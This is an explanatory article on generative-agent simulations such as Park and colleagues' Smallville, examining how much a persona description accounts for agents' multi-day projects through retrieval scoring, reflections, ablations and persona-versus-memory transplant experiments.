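# Persona descriptions and the long-running projects of simulated agents

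## How a persona description reaches an agent's plans

A generative-agent simulation is a computer model of a group of people in which a large language model, called the base model, writes what each person plans, does and says. Researchers build such simulations to prototype social platforms, fill game worlds with characters and try out theories of social behaviour. Each simulated person, or agent, consists of a store of text about that person and a program that sends parts of this text to the base model and turns the replies into actions. Before the simulation starts, its designers write a persona seed, which is a short description of the agent's identity, occupation, traits and relationships. A run is one complete execution of the simulation from its starting conditions.

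Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, introduced the design that several later systems borrow. They put 25 agents into Smallville, a town in the style of the game The Sims, with a café, a college, a park and a pharmacy, and let them interact for two simulated days. The base model was gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. They describe the agents as planning, deciding and remembering, and explain in a footnote that such wording is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency. Every verb of this kind is best read the same way.

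Over the two days, some agents kept working on projects larger than a day's errands, such as Klaus Mueller's research paper and Eddy Lin's musical composition. How much the seed description accounts for these projects depends first on how its text enters the prompt that produces a plan. The pharmacist John Lin is a convenient example because Park and colleagues print his seed description in full.

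### From a paragraph to a list of memories

John's seed is a single paragraph that describes him as a shopkeeper at the Willow Market and Pharmacy who "loves to help people" and is always looking for ways to make it easier for his customers to get their medication. His wife, Mei, is a college professor, and his son, Eddy, studies music theory. The rest of the paragraph lists neighbours and friends, including Tom Moreno, a pharmacy colleague with whom John likes to discuss local politics.

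The program splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as a separate record in John's memory stream, the dated log of an agent's observations, plans and reflections. Of John's ten records, one describes his work and his attitude to it, one identifies Tom as a colleague, and the other eight concern family, neighbours and friends. None of them mentions anything that John is trying to finish.

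As the simulation runs, the program keeps adding records of what John does and notices, so the ten seed records soon form a small part of the stream. Park and colleagues describe the seed records as starting points and expect the agent's behaviour to evolve as newer records accumulate. John's occupation therefore still shapes his plans on the second day only if the program keeps finding the one line that mentions it.

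### Retrieval, with two memories scored by hand

A base model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Park and colleagues add that a full memory stream would distract it in any case. So the program scores all memories against a query, which is a short text about the matter at hand, and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit. The score is a weighted sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

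Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The three components work as follows.

- Recency equals 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. The age of the memory does not enter into it.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The base model supplies it once, when the program creates the memory, in answer to a prompt that places brushing one's teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. Cleaning up a room received a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.
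- Relevance is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, one of the memory and one of the query. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists approaches 1 as the meanings converge.

Before adding the components, the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value among the memories and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest.

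Suppose the query is "John Lin's current daily occupation", which follows a form the system actually uses. The raw figures here are invented for illustration, but the constants are the published ones. The least recently accessed memory in the stream was last accessed 48 hours ago, and another was accessed just now, so raw recency runs from 0.786 to 1. Importance runs from 1 to 9, and similarity to the query from 0.70 to 0.90.

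| | Seed record: John is a pharmacy shopkeeper | Observation: John is eating breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieval | 24 | 1 |
| Recency, raw | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Recency, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Importance, raw | 5 | 1 |
| Importance, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Similarity, raw | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Relevance, rescaled | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Score | 1.87 | 1.18 |

The seed record scores higher than the breakfast record, although the breakfast is much more recent. It would still score higher if it were the least recently retrieved memory in the stream, with a recency of 0 and a score of 1.40. Retrieving the record also renews its recency, so if the program runs the same query an hour later, the seed record has a recency of 0.98 and a score of 2.38. A line that answers a recurring question therefore becomes easier to retrieve each time the question recurs.

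The seed record has this advantage for questions about occupation and few others. If the query had been about John's meals, the breakfast record would have scored higher. A newer memory on the same subject can also outscore the seed record. If John had decided an hour ago to run for mayor, a record of that decision with an importance of 9 and a similarity of 0.86 would score 2.78. The base model would still receive the seed record if there was room for both, but the two records together would describe a pharmacist who is running for mayor.

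### The summary and the day's plan

The program repeats the query about occupation because it uses a short summary of the agent in many of its prompts. At regular intervals it runs three retrievals, one on the agent's core characteristics, one on his current daily occupation and one on his feeling about his recent progress in life. The base model summarizes each set of results, and the program combines the three summaries with the agent's name, age and traits and stores the combined text for reuse. Two of the three queries cover nearly the same information as the seed. The name, age and traits are added without retrieval, and Park and colleagues describe no step that changes them.

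The prompt for the day's plan begins with the agent's summary. In the example that Park and colleagues print, for John's son Eddy, the prompt gives his name, his age (19) and three innate traits (friendly, outgoing, hospitable). It then describes his studies, a composition he wants to spend more hours on, and briefly, his previous day. It ends with the date and a line introducing Eddy's plan for today, followed by the number 1. The base model completes the list with five to eight broad items. The program stores this plan in the memory stream and has the model break it into hours, then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture at Stanford University, Park (2024) reduces the planning prompt to two parts, a summary description of the agent and the agent's current status.

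On the day that Park and colleagues trace for John, he has opened the pharmacy counter by 9 a.m. This is the most direct way a seed description affects a plan. The designers wrote that he keeps shop at a pharmacy, and that detail was carried into his summary and then into his plan for the day.

The plan also helps keep an agent's actions coherent over time, which the seed could not do alone. Park and colleagues considered prompting a model with Klaus Mueller's background and the time of day, and asking only for his next action. Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock. Each action would suit the character and the hour, but the sequence would make no sense. A project that takes more than one sitting needs some record of what the agent has done and what it intends to do next, and in this architecture the stored plan provides much of that record.

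Besides influencing the morning plan, the summary opens the prompts used to decide where an action should take place, whether the agent should react to an event and what the agent should say. In one published example, John comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The prompt begins with John's summary, followed by the sighting, what John's memory contains about Eddy and the question of whether John should react. John then asks Eddy about his composition. A few sentences written before the run may therefore influence dozens of small decisions in a single day.

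### Why the base model continues in character

This depends on the base model responding to a description of a pharmacist with the behaviour of a pharmacist. It does so because it learned to predict how text continues from a very large body of human writing, in which people who run pharmacies open the counter, advise customers and check the stock. After a description of John and the start of a list of his plans, such tasks are the probable continuation, and the model need not have any wish to sell medicine to produce them. Park and colleagues similarly argue that the models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data, and that a narrowly defined context draws out a believable part of it.

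The base model fills in whatever the seed leaves out. John's seed does not specify opening hours or breakfast, so the model supplies both from what is usual. Sometimes the model adds too much. When an interviewer asked the agent Yuriko Yamamoto about her neighbour Adam Smith, she described him as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*, a book by his eighteenth-century namesake. The name in the seed was enough to bring in a biography that no designer had intended. An agent can acquire an aim in the same way, with the seed providing a cue and the model supplying most of the content. If an agent has no persona, the model has no such cue and must work from the situation alone.

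### How actions return to memory

The program records everything John does in his memory stream as observations that later retrievals can return. It also prompts the base model for reflections, which are general statements about the agent or others, whenever the importance scores of the latest events total more than 150. In Smallville, this happened roughly two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes three questions they could answer. The program uses these questions as queries, and the model infers five insights from the retrieved memories, citing the records that support each one. The program also adds these insights to the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them.

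The line about John's work leads to a day at the counter, which produces records about customers and prescriptions. A likely reflection on those records is that John is devoted to his customers, and that reflection would score well the next time the program searches for his core characteristics. The designers' claim about John then appears as a conclusion drawn from his own history. Persona and memory are therefore not independent sources of an agent's behaviour in this architecture, and anyone who attributes a project to accumulated memory still has to explain how those memories arose.

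The loop can also move an agent away from its seed. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, was planning a Valentine's Day party, and other agents suggested additions such as a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. These ideas did not fit her character, but she rarely refused one. When an interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made their agents too cooperative. If they are right, Isabella's new interest came from other agents' suggestions through her memory, and the underlying model's tendency to cooperate led her to adopt it.

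Park and colleagues measured how much the stored material affects agents' answers in interviews. They interviewed agents at the end of the two days under several versions of the architecture, and 100 people ranked the answers by believability. The full architecture scored 29.89 on TrueSkill, a scale that turns rankings into scores. The score fell to 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections and plans, and 21.21 without any access to the memory stream. Answers that crowdworkers had written in the agents' names scored 22.95. Memory therefore makes a large difference to whether an agent sounds like itself. The comparison does not show how much the seed and the stored material each contribute to an agent's aims, because it covers only interview answers and includes no condition that removes the seed and keeps everything else.

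### What designers store as identity

John's paragraph mixes different kinds of facts, which the prompt for Eddy separates somewhat better. Eddy's age and traits have their own lines. Some of the sentences that follow describe him in general, as a student who loves to explore musical styles, and others report his current work. This distinction matters for long projects because a designer would naturally describe one in a sentence about current work. It also matters whether that sentence stays the same. If the program repeats it every morning, the agent will return to the same work with little help from memory. If the base model rewrites it from recent memories, the aim can change or disappear, so it is more notable when an agent keeps to it for a week.

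Park and colleagues describe a summary of each Smallville agent that includes its current occupation. The program renews this summary at regular intervals, but they do not say how long the intervals are. A Chinese-language walkthrough of the released code, *Generative agents 代码分析 三*, adds that the program compares dates at every step to detect a new day and passes the result to the planning function, because agents form their long-term plans at the start of a day. The code it quotes does not show whether a new day also triggers a rewrite of the text about current work.

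The walkthrough shows that a new simulation usually starts as a copy of an existing one, including its agents' saved memories, and that a separate command loads further memories from a file. An agent may therefore begin a run with much more text than the paragraph its designers wrote. A reader who has only that paragraph could mistake an aim the agent inherited for one it formed during the run.

Other programmers have separated lasting facts from current ones differently. LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, contains its own version of a generative agent, with one field for traits and another for status. A comment in the code calls the traits permanent. The comment beside the status also describes it as something the user wishes to keep fixed, although the field's name might suggest that it changes.

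*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) extends the Smallville design with a more detailed seed. Each agent starts with a name, an age, a list of descriptive sentences, a few personality traits and an example of a day plan. The program uses the example, traits and description to plan each new day, then divides the plan into hours and quarter-hours. An example day is a much stronger instruction than anything in John's original paragraph. If it reserves the afternoon for a certain piece of work, the base model can copy that pattern, so we learn little about the effect of a character description from an agent that spends its afternoons on that work.

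Even an aim stated plainly in a seed may come from a language model, if a model wrote the seed. Wang and colleagues took John and Eddy Lin mostly from the Smallville paper, but they also built worlds around the television series *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. For those characters, they had ChatGPT 3.5 write the descriptions and example days from information about the characters before the first episode, and then used the same model to run the agents.

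Humanoid Agents also starts with numbers. Each agent has an emotion, initially neutral, and five basic needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy) on a scale from 0 to 10. Energy starts at 10 and the others at 5. The program also records how close the agent feels to each of the others as a number. When a need falls to 3 or below, or the emotion is no longer neutral, the program describes that state in words and asks the base model whether the plan should change. To test the effect, Wang and colleagues set one need at a time to zero for eight characters and simulated a day. The time agents spent on activities serving the need rose on average by 156% for health, 56% for energy, 35% for fullness and 12% for social contact, but fell by 9% for fun. The health figure may be unreliable, because in a separate check the system judged that 34% of activities improved the agent's health,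 while human annotators put the share at 4.9%. For example, the system counted John's handling of other people's medication as good for his own health. Still, the hungry and tired agents did rearrange their days while their persona text stayed the same. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results for fun and social contact partly to agents soon returning to other priorities, including work, so an agent's occupation appears to have helped return the plan to its usual course.

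### Projects and the four grades of aim

A project is an aim that an agent returns to across several planning periods, each of which is one simulated day in Smallville. Asking Eddy about the composition is a single action for John, and opening the counter every morning is a routine, because nothing carries over from one morning to the next. He would have a project if he set out to shorten the wait for prescriptions, tried a new arrangement one day and improved it over the following days. Two simulated days can show little more than the start of a project.

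To compare an agent's projects with its seed, this reference grades each aim by how much of it the seed already contains. Neither Park and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues use these four grades. An aim is *stated* if the seed names it. Before the run began, the designers of Smallville gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, so the party is a stated aim. An aim is *implied* if the seed makes it the expected choice. John is always looking for easier ways to provide medication, so working out a faster system for prescriptions would be an implied aim. An aim is *open* if the seed allows it among many others. John likes to talk about local politics, so he might organise a debate between candidates, but he might just as well go on talking to Tom. An aim is *unimplied* if the seed gives no reason to expect it, for instance if John began to spend his evenings charting the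 stars.

The line between implied and open aims is a matter of judgement, because what one reader expects of a pharmacist may surprise another. Someone who already knows how the run ended will also tend to find hints of that ending in the persona description. A careful study would have several people grade the possible aims from the description alone, before they see what the agent did.

A grade describes how an aim relates to a text but doesn't identify what caused the aim. Users of Smallville could address an agent as its "inner voice", and when one of them told John this way that he was going to run against Sam Moore in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. Judged by his seed, the candidacy is an open aim, but it came from the user. It is just as easy to credit a line in the seed with a project it matches but didn't cause. A pharmacist whose seed lacked the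 line about easier medication might devise the same faster system for prescriptions, because the base model associates such improvements with pharmacists. To find out whether the line caused the project, researchers have to run the simulation again with the line changed or removed.

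## Smallville's projects compared with the text their authors wrote

Park and colleagues print only one of Smallville's 25 seeds in full, John Lin's. For the other residents, they give only fragments, such as a planning prompt, some interview answers and a few remarks about what they specified before the run. These are enough to grade several projects, with varying confidence.

### Klaus Mueller's research paper

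Klaus is a 20-year-old sociology student at Oak Hill College, and his research paper takes up much of his published schedule. In his plan for 12 February, he reads and takes notes at his dorm-room desk for three hours from 9 a.m. In another example, he reads over lunch at Hobbs Cafe, works on the paper in the library at 1 p.m. and takes a walk in the park at 3 p.m. In his interview, he said he would be working on the paper at the library at 6 p.m. and would probably still be studying for it at 10 p.m.

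Klaus's research also affected whom he wanted to see. When a user asked him to choose one person to spend an hour with, the version of him without reflections named Wolfgang Schulz, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. The version with reflections could draw on general statements that Klaus was passionate about research and that Maria Lopez worked hard on her own research, and it chose Maria.

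Park and colleagues do not print Klaus's seed. The closest text is his answer when an interviewer asked him to introduce himself. He says he studies sociology, is "passionate about social justice and exploring different perspectives", and is currently researching "the effects of gentrification in low-income communities". The planning prompt for Eddy Lin also gives his studies first, then his love of exploring musical styles, then his current work. Klaus was probably paraphrasing a summary based on a seed that followed the same pattern and already mentioned his research paper, which would make the project a stated aim.

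If the seed mentioned only sociology and social justice, the paper and its topic would need separate grades. The seed would imply some piece of academic writing, because students write papers. It would not imply gentrification as the topic, since the same description suits a paper on policing or school funding.

By the end of the run, Klaus had also picked up interests that had little to do with his course. Asked what inspired him most, he mentioned local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, along with Abigail Chen's art project. Sam Moore was running for mayor, John Lin sold medicine and Wolfgang liked mathematical music composition, so these subjects probably entered Klaus's memory stream through conversation. None of them appears in his published plans.

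One reflection in that stream describes Klaus as dedicated to his research on gentrification and cites four earlier records as evidence. The base model inferred this dedication from other sentences about reading and writing, so the reflection does not show that Klaus is committed to the research. Park and colleagues, in their footnote on agency, compare the agents to animated Disney characters and write that their behaviours "do not imply genuine agency". The program stores statements that Klaus is working on a paper, but no paper exists, and Park and colleagues describe no step in which the program writes one.

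### Eddy Lin's composition

In the prompt that Park and colleagues print for Eddy's plan on Wednesday 13 February, he "is working on a composition project for his college class", and the base model scheduled work on his new composition from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. Within those hours, he was to brainstorm ideas at 1:00, have a snack at 4:00, take a short walk at 4:05 and tidy his workspace at 4:50. When his father came home and asked how the piece was going, Eddy said that his walks in the garden cleared his head and gave him inspiration.

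The most likely grade for Eddy's composition is "stated", because the sentence about his class project reads like a designer's note on current work. This is uncertain because the sentence appears in a prompt that the program assembles during the run, so it could come from the seed or from a later record. John's seed separately describes Eddy as "a student studying music theory", which by itself would at most imply a composition.

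Other details probably came from the run. The prompt adds that Eddy is excited about the piece and wants to spend more hours on it in the coming days. This matches the summary query about his feelings on recent progress, and the base model could have drawn it from his memories. Eddy also told John at breakfast that the composition was due that week. The prompt includes no deadline, but college assignments usually have one.

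Wednesday's session oddly begins with brainstorming, although the piece was already under way. A human composer might brainstorm for a new section. One would also expect this from a program that gives the base model a sentence about a composition every morning but never any music.

### John, Mei and Maria

John's seed implies a project of making medication easier to get, but Park and colleagues report no attempt to improve anything at the pharmacy. In their account, he opens the counter, talks to his family about Eddy's music and discusses Sam's chances in the election with Tom Moreno. A reader who starts from the known projects and looks for matching lines in the seeds will miss cases like this, where a line led to no reported project.

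The same seed describes his wife, Mei, as "a college professor". On the morning the authors trace, she leaves home to teach and to work on a research paper. Her job implies this project, since professors are expected to do research, but nobody reports the paper's subject.

Maria's description mentions that she has a crush on Klaus. On the evening before the Valentine's Day party, she invited him to go with her, and he accepted. In an interview for PC Gamer's *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'*, Park says that the team knew about the crush but did not expect Maria to ask Klaus out. Judged by the team's expectations before the run, her description left this aim open, though a reader who knows about the crush will probably think the description implied the invitation.

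Maria's crush also qualifies a claim in the paper's abstract. Park and colleagues describe the invitations and the dates there as growing from a single idea given to one agent, that Isabella Rodriguez wanted to hold a party. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that they also wrote the crush. The agents still had to spread the news and turn up, but at least one of the dates came partly from a persona description.

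| Resident | Published text | Reported behaviour | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Mueller | Sociology student concerned with social justice (interview) | Works on a paper about gentrification | Probably stated |
| Eddy Lin | Working on a composition for class (planning prompt) | Works on the composition | Probably stated |
| John Lin | Looks for ways to make getting medication easier (seed) | No such project reported | Implied, but not pursued |
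| Mei Lin | College professor (John's seed) | Works on a research paper | Implied |
| Maria Lopez | Has a crush on Klaus (authors' remark) | Invites him to the party | Implied or open |
| Isabella Rodriguez | Intends to hold a party (authors' remark) | Organises the party | Stated |
| Sam Moore | Is running for mayor (authors' remark) | Tells others about his candidacy | Stated |

Maria's invitation is a single action, not a project, but it is useful here because the designers stated what they expected. Two other residents have projects, but there is too little published text to grade them. Latoya Williams told Sam that she was taking photographs for a project, and when he later asked about it, she said it was going well. The exchange shows that Sam's program retrieved their first meeting, but it is weak evidence that Latoya did any further work. Rajiv Patel, a painter, was preparing for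 a show, which his seed already implies if it calls him a painter.

### What the interviews tested

At the end of the run, Park and colleagues asked the agents 25 interview questions, five on each of five abilities: self-knowledge, memory, planning, reacting and reflecting. They tested the full architecture and three ablations, which are versions with some components disabled. For a human comparison, a different crowdworker for each agent watched a replay of its two days and answered in its voice. Four of these sets of answers failed a basic quality check, and other workers rewrote them.

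The 100 evaluators each watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent and could read its whole memory stream. They then saw one question from each category and ranked the five answers to each question by believability. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several sets of ranks differ more than chance would explain, gave H(4) = 150.29 and p < 0.001. Every pair of conditions differed significantly except the two lowest-rated, the crowdworkers and the version without access to the memory stream.

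The authors put the gap between that version and the full architecture at 8.16 standard deviations. They use the standard deviations of the TrueSkill ratings, which measure uncertainty about each rating and shrink as more rankings come in. The figure therefore shows that the order of the two versions is reliable, not that evaluators found one set of answers eight standard deviations more believable in the ordinary sense.

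None of the conditions gave an agent a different persona. The most restricted version comes closest to removing the persona, because the program stores the seed as records in the memory stream and this version could read nothing there. Park and colleagues do not say whether it still received the agent's name, age and traits by another route. Even if it received no persona text, it had also lost every observation, plan and reflection, so its poor score could come from any of these losses.

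The restrictions also applied only during the interviews. All the agents had already spent two days in the town with the full architecture, and each version answered from some part of the resulting memories. Park and colleagues chose this design because agents in separate simulations would have ended up in different situations, making their answers hard to compare. The design suits a study of interview answers, but it doesn't show whether Klaus would have kept working on his paper without reflections, or without the sentence that probably started it.

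Believability is an awkward measure for studying an agent's aims. The evaluators could see the agent's history, including the records made from its seed, so an answer close to the seed had a good chance of seeming believable. If Klaus had abandoned sociology for astronomy, they might have ranked his answers lower for being out of character, even though researchers studying his aims would need to record that change.

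An experiment on the persona would vary its text and leave the other components unchanged. *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations* describes such an ablation, in which the researchers removed layers of polarizing identity from agents on a simulated social network. Small changes altered the results considerably, and after some removals agents began to form ties across party lines. The researchers measured whom agents connected with, so their results don't show how much of a long project depends on a seed.

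### What the town run measured

In their other evaluation, Park and colleagues measured how information spread, how relationships formed and whether agents coordinated over a two-day run of the whole town. At the start, only Sam knew of his candidacy and only Isabella knew of her party, because the authors had written each plan into that agent's memory. By the end, eight agents (32%) knew about the candidacy and thirteen (52%) about the party. The authors searched the memory streams for the conversations that had passed on the news and found that no agent had made up what it knew.

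The Smallville researchers counted two agents as having a relationship if each knew of the other. With 25 agents, there are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 possible pairs. The share of pairs with a relationship rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. Of the 453 answers about other residents that the researchers checked, six (1.3%) were hallucinated.

Twelve agents received invitations to the party and five came. In interviews with the seven absentees, three cited conflicting commitments, while the other four expressed interest but had not planned to attend. Rajiv, one of the three, said he was too busy with his upcoming show. This is a rare sign of one agent's project competing with another's, but it is only his explanation in an interview, and Park and colleagues do not report what he did during the party.

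These measurements follow the spread of two aims that the authors supplied. They show that a sentence in one agent's memory can affect the plans of several others, which is a result about coordination. To learn where projects come from, the authors would have had to list each agent's projects and trace them back, but they did not count projects. The run also had no condition with altered or missing seeds.

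### One run, selected examples and hindsight

The town run took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees, which helps to explain why Park and colleagues report figures from only one run. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Affordable Generative Agents*, simulated the same town with a cheaper architecture and found that 4 to 12 agents heard about Sam's candidacy and 12 to 17 heard about the party, depending on the run. Their changes to the architecture may account for part of the difference, but their own runs vary enough that the original count of eight for the candidacy could easily have been different.

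Agents may vary less in what they do than in whom they happen to talk to. Yu and colleagues also counted the kinds of activity that Klaus, Maria and Isabella produced in repeated runs of a three-person town. New kinds stopped appearing after enough runs, and the agents' activities closely matched their profiles. Random sampling by the base model mostly changed the wording. This is some evidence that the seeds strongly influence daily activities, although Yu and colleagues give no measure of the match and did not rewrite the profiles to test this influence. The town and the base model also stayed the same, and either could have limited the range of activities.

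Inserting randomly chosen memories into the prompts widened the range of activities. In one case, the program gave Isabella a record that a toilet was idle, and she decided to clean it before her guests arrived for the party. This new activity still served the party, an aim that her designers had written.

The choice of examples is harder to correct for. The 2023 paper uses Klaus to illustrate reflection and Eddy to illustrate planning because they make the architecture easy to follow. Park and colleagues mention work that would take more than a day for roughly ten of the 25 residents, often in half a sentence. The others may have had projects that nobody reported, or may have spent both days on meals, shifts and conversation. Estimating how often projects follow the seed descriptions requires data on all 25 residents, including any who had no projects.

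Hindsight affects the grading. Klaus wrote his paper on gentrification, but his concern for social justice would look like just as clear a hint of his topic if he had written about prisons or the minimum wage.

### A blind matching test

A matching test would deal with both selection and hindsight. Someone who has never seen the seeds would read each agent's full log and describe its main project in a sentence. They would leave out names, places and employers, since a judge could otherwise match "the Lin family's garden" without thinking about aims. The same details would be removed from the seeds, and both sets would be shuffled. A judge who has not seen the run would then pair each of the 25 project descriptions with one of the 25 seeds.

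A judge who pairs projects with seeds at random has a 1 in 25 chance of giving any project the right seed, so the average number of correct pairs is 25 × 1/25 = 1. The pairs affect one another, because no seed can be used twice, but this does not change the average. With three projects, for instance, there are six ways to pair them with seeds. In one, all three pairs are correct, in three, one pair is correct, and in two, none are. That makes six correct pairs across the six ways, an average of one. If some agents have no project, the researchers can leave out those agents and their seeds, and the average will still be one.

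Random pairing usually gives a result close to that average. With 25 projects, a judge who pairs at random gets none right about 37% of the time, one right another 37%, two right 18%, three right 6%, and four or more right about 1.9%. A judge who gets ten right has almost certainly found a connection between the projects and the text.

That connection might reflect only occupation. Suppose, for illustration, that the 25 residents have 15 different occupations, and that every project reveals its owner's occupation. A judge who used only this information would match each project to the right occupation and guess among the residents who share it. Five students would yield 5 × 1/5 = 1 correct pair on average, as would two shopkeepers or a single painter. The expected total is therefore one per occupation, or 15. A score of 15 would be far above chance without showing that traits, relationships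 or anything else in the seeds had shaped the projects.

Stated aims need a separate check, because anyone can match a seed that mentions a composition with a project to write one. The researchers could run the test twice with different judges, giving one group complete seeds and the other seeds without the sentences about current work. If the judges averaged 22 correct pairs with the complete seeds and 15 with the shortened ones, most of the success beyond what occupation explains would come from aims that the designers had written down. The test would have to cover several runs to show that the result was not peculiar to one. Even a perfect score would show only that seeds and projects are correlated, not that the seeds caused the projects.

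There seems to be no published matching test of Smallville's projects. Park and colleagues' evaluators knew which agent they were judging and could see its memories. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, but only to rate whether activities and dialogue came from a human or an AI. On a scale where 5 is most human-like, the original architecture scored 3.13 for activities and 3.97 for dialogue. The main sign of AI in GPT-4's judgments was that the agents planned their days in such minute detail.

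## Experiments that change or exchange personas

Changing only the persona of a Smallville agent is awkward because its seed is stored in the same memory stream as everything the agent later does. In the simulation that Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) built for *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, each agent's persona is a fixed text in its system prompt, and its memory is a separate store that starts empty. The researchers could therefore give one agent (the recipient) the persona or the memory of another (the donor), which they call a transplant.

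### Fifty agents without a task

The simulation has 50 agents, with personas from Nemotron-Personas, a persona bank (a collection of ready-made descriptions) matched to real population statistics. The base model is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. The agents meet only on three platforms: a public feed like Twitter, a private messaging service and a set of group workspaces like Slack. The agents have no assigned goal, role or circle of friends.

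An agent's turn begins when a notification arrives or after half an hour without activity. The agent checks its notifications and may then read, reply, post, write to its memory, check again or stop. It chooses what to write down, whereas Smallville's program logged every observation automatically. Alisch and colleagues expect the persona to affect this choice. An agent with an anxious persona, for example, would be more likely to note that others had ignored it.

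They ran this world ten times from the same starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total. The runs differed only because of the base model's random sampling and the timing shifts it caused. Comparing them gives a measure of ordinary variation, which Smallville's single run could not.

### What recurred across the runs

In every run, the agents contacted many others during the first hours and then settled on a few. Alisch and colleagues call a pair sustained if the two agents had contact in at least seven consecutive hours. Reading the other's post counts as contact. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among the fifty agents, about 81 became sustained in an average run.

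Twenty-three pairs became sustained in four or more of the ten runs. If every pair had the same chance of about 6.6% in each run, the expected number would be 3.5. Sociable agents explain part of the excess, since they have many partners in every run and so tend to meet the same ones. Shuffling who the partners were, while keeping each agent's number of partners, raised the expected number to 12.2. The actual number was still nearly twice what chance and sociability would produce.

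In the same counts, 370 of the 544 different pairs that became sustained at some point did so in only one run each. An average run had 81 sustained friendships, and almost half of them (37) were not sustained in any other run, so a single run can be misleading.

Although some pairs recurred across runs that used the same personas, similarity between two agents' personalities did not predict whether they would pair up, and similarity between their persona texts predicted it only weakly. Their first conversation predicted it better. The researchers scored messages with probes, which use a language model's internal activity to estimate how strongly a text expresses a trait or an emotion. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact became sustained at 1.24 times the normal rate, and the figure for traits was 1.30. However, these scores added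 almost nothing to a simpler predictor, the amount that the two agents had written to each other in those hours.

In this world, the personas had a clearer effect on how agents expressed themselves than on whose company they chose. An agent's test results at the first checkpoint, when its memory was still empty, were significantly related to its average expression on 199 of 241 trait scales but only 2 of 11 emotion scales.

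Most summary figures were also stable. Of 37 measures of the network and of agents' behaviour, 32 met the researchers' criterion, a standard deviation across runs of no more than 0.71 times the mean. That limit is generous, but half of the measures they plot varied by 17% or less. None of the 37 records what an agent was trying to accomplish, so the runs do not show whether the same persona would take up the same project twice.

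### Checkpoints and the personality battery

The program saved a complete copy of each agent at eleven scheduled checkpoints over 65 hours, so that the researchers could test the agents without disturbing them. Each copy contained the agent's persona, memory, conversation history and model settings. The researchers gave the copies 40 tasks, including personality questionnaires, while the originals carried on in the simulation. Smallville's agents, by contrast, were interviewed only at the end.

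The battery yields 105 measurements per agent. Standardizing them let the researchers treat each agent as a point in 105-dimensional space, where agents with similar answers lie close together.

For the transplants they needed a donor that stood out, so in a separate run they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. Its answers put it far outside the group at every checkpoint. They measured every agent's distance from the centre of the ordinary agents and rescaled it so that 0 is the centre and 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached. Two ordinary agents would both lie near 0, so a transplant between them would barely show on this scale. This helps explain why they chose an extreme donor, but it also means the results concern an unusual case.

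### Persona transplants and memory transplants

Twenty ordinary agents served as recipients. In the memory transplant, an agent kept its own persona and received the authoritarian agent's memory. In the persona transplant, it kept its own memory and received the authoritarian persona. Alisch and colleagues tested each combination at ten checkpoints and averaged the results for each pair. The average positions are listed below in order along the line.

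| Position | Agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | Centre of the ordinary agents |
| 0.187 | Average ordinary agent |
| 0.567 | Ordinary memory with authoritarian persona |
| 0.604 | Ordinary persona with authoritarian memory |
| 0.898 | Unmodified authoritarian agent |
| 1 | Farthest point of the authoritarian agent |

Transplanting either the persona or the memory moved the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. The memory transplant moved it slightly farther, by 0.037 on average, and did so in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.022). The researchers detected no difference in the single pair they examined first. Memory's advantage is therefore small, and it is safer to conclude that neither persona nor memory dominated.

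When twenty different personas received the same authoritarian memory, their distances from the centre had a standard deviation of 0.043. When the authoritarian persona was combined with twenty different memories, the standard deviation was 0.075. Alisch and colleagues infer that which memory an agent carries matters more than which persona it has. This is tentative because it rests on one donor, and the recipients' personas might have more effect with another donor's memory.

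### Why the two shares do not add up

These figures can't be read as separate shares of the behaviour due to persona and memory, because the shares would add up to more than 100%. The distance from the average ordinary agent to the donor is 0.898 − 0.187 = 0.711. The persona transplant covers 0.380 of it, or 53%, and the memory transplant covers 0.417, or 59%. Together they make 112%, although an agent with both the donor's persona and the donor's memory is the donor, at 100%.

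How much the persona and the memory each contribute depends on which is added first. If an ordinary agent first receives the donor's persona, it moves 53% of the way, and the donor's memory adds the remaining 47%. If the memory comes first, it accounts for 59% and the persona for 41%. Nothing in the experiment makes either order the correct one.

Some overlap is expected because the authoritarian agent wrote its own memory, and its persona influenced which events it recorded and how it described them. An agent that receives this memory therefore also receives much of the donor's character, even without the persona text. Memory depends on persona in the same way in Smallville, and a transplant cannot remove that dependence.

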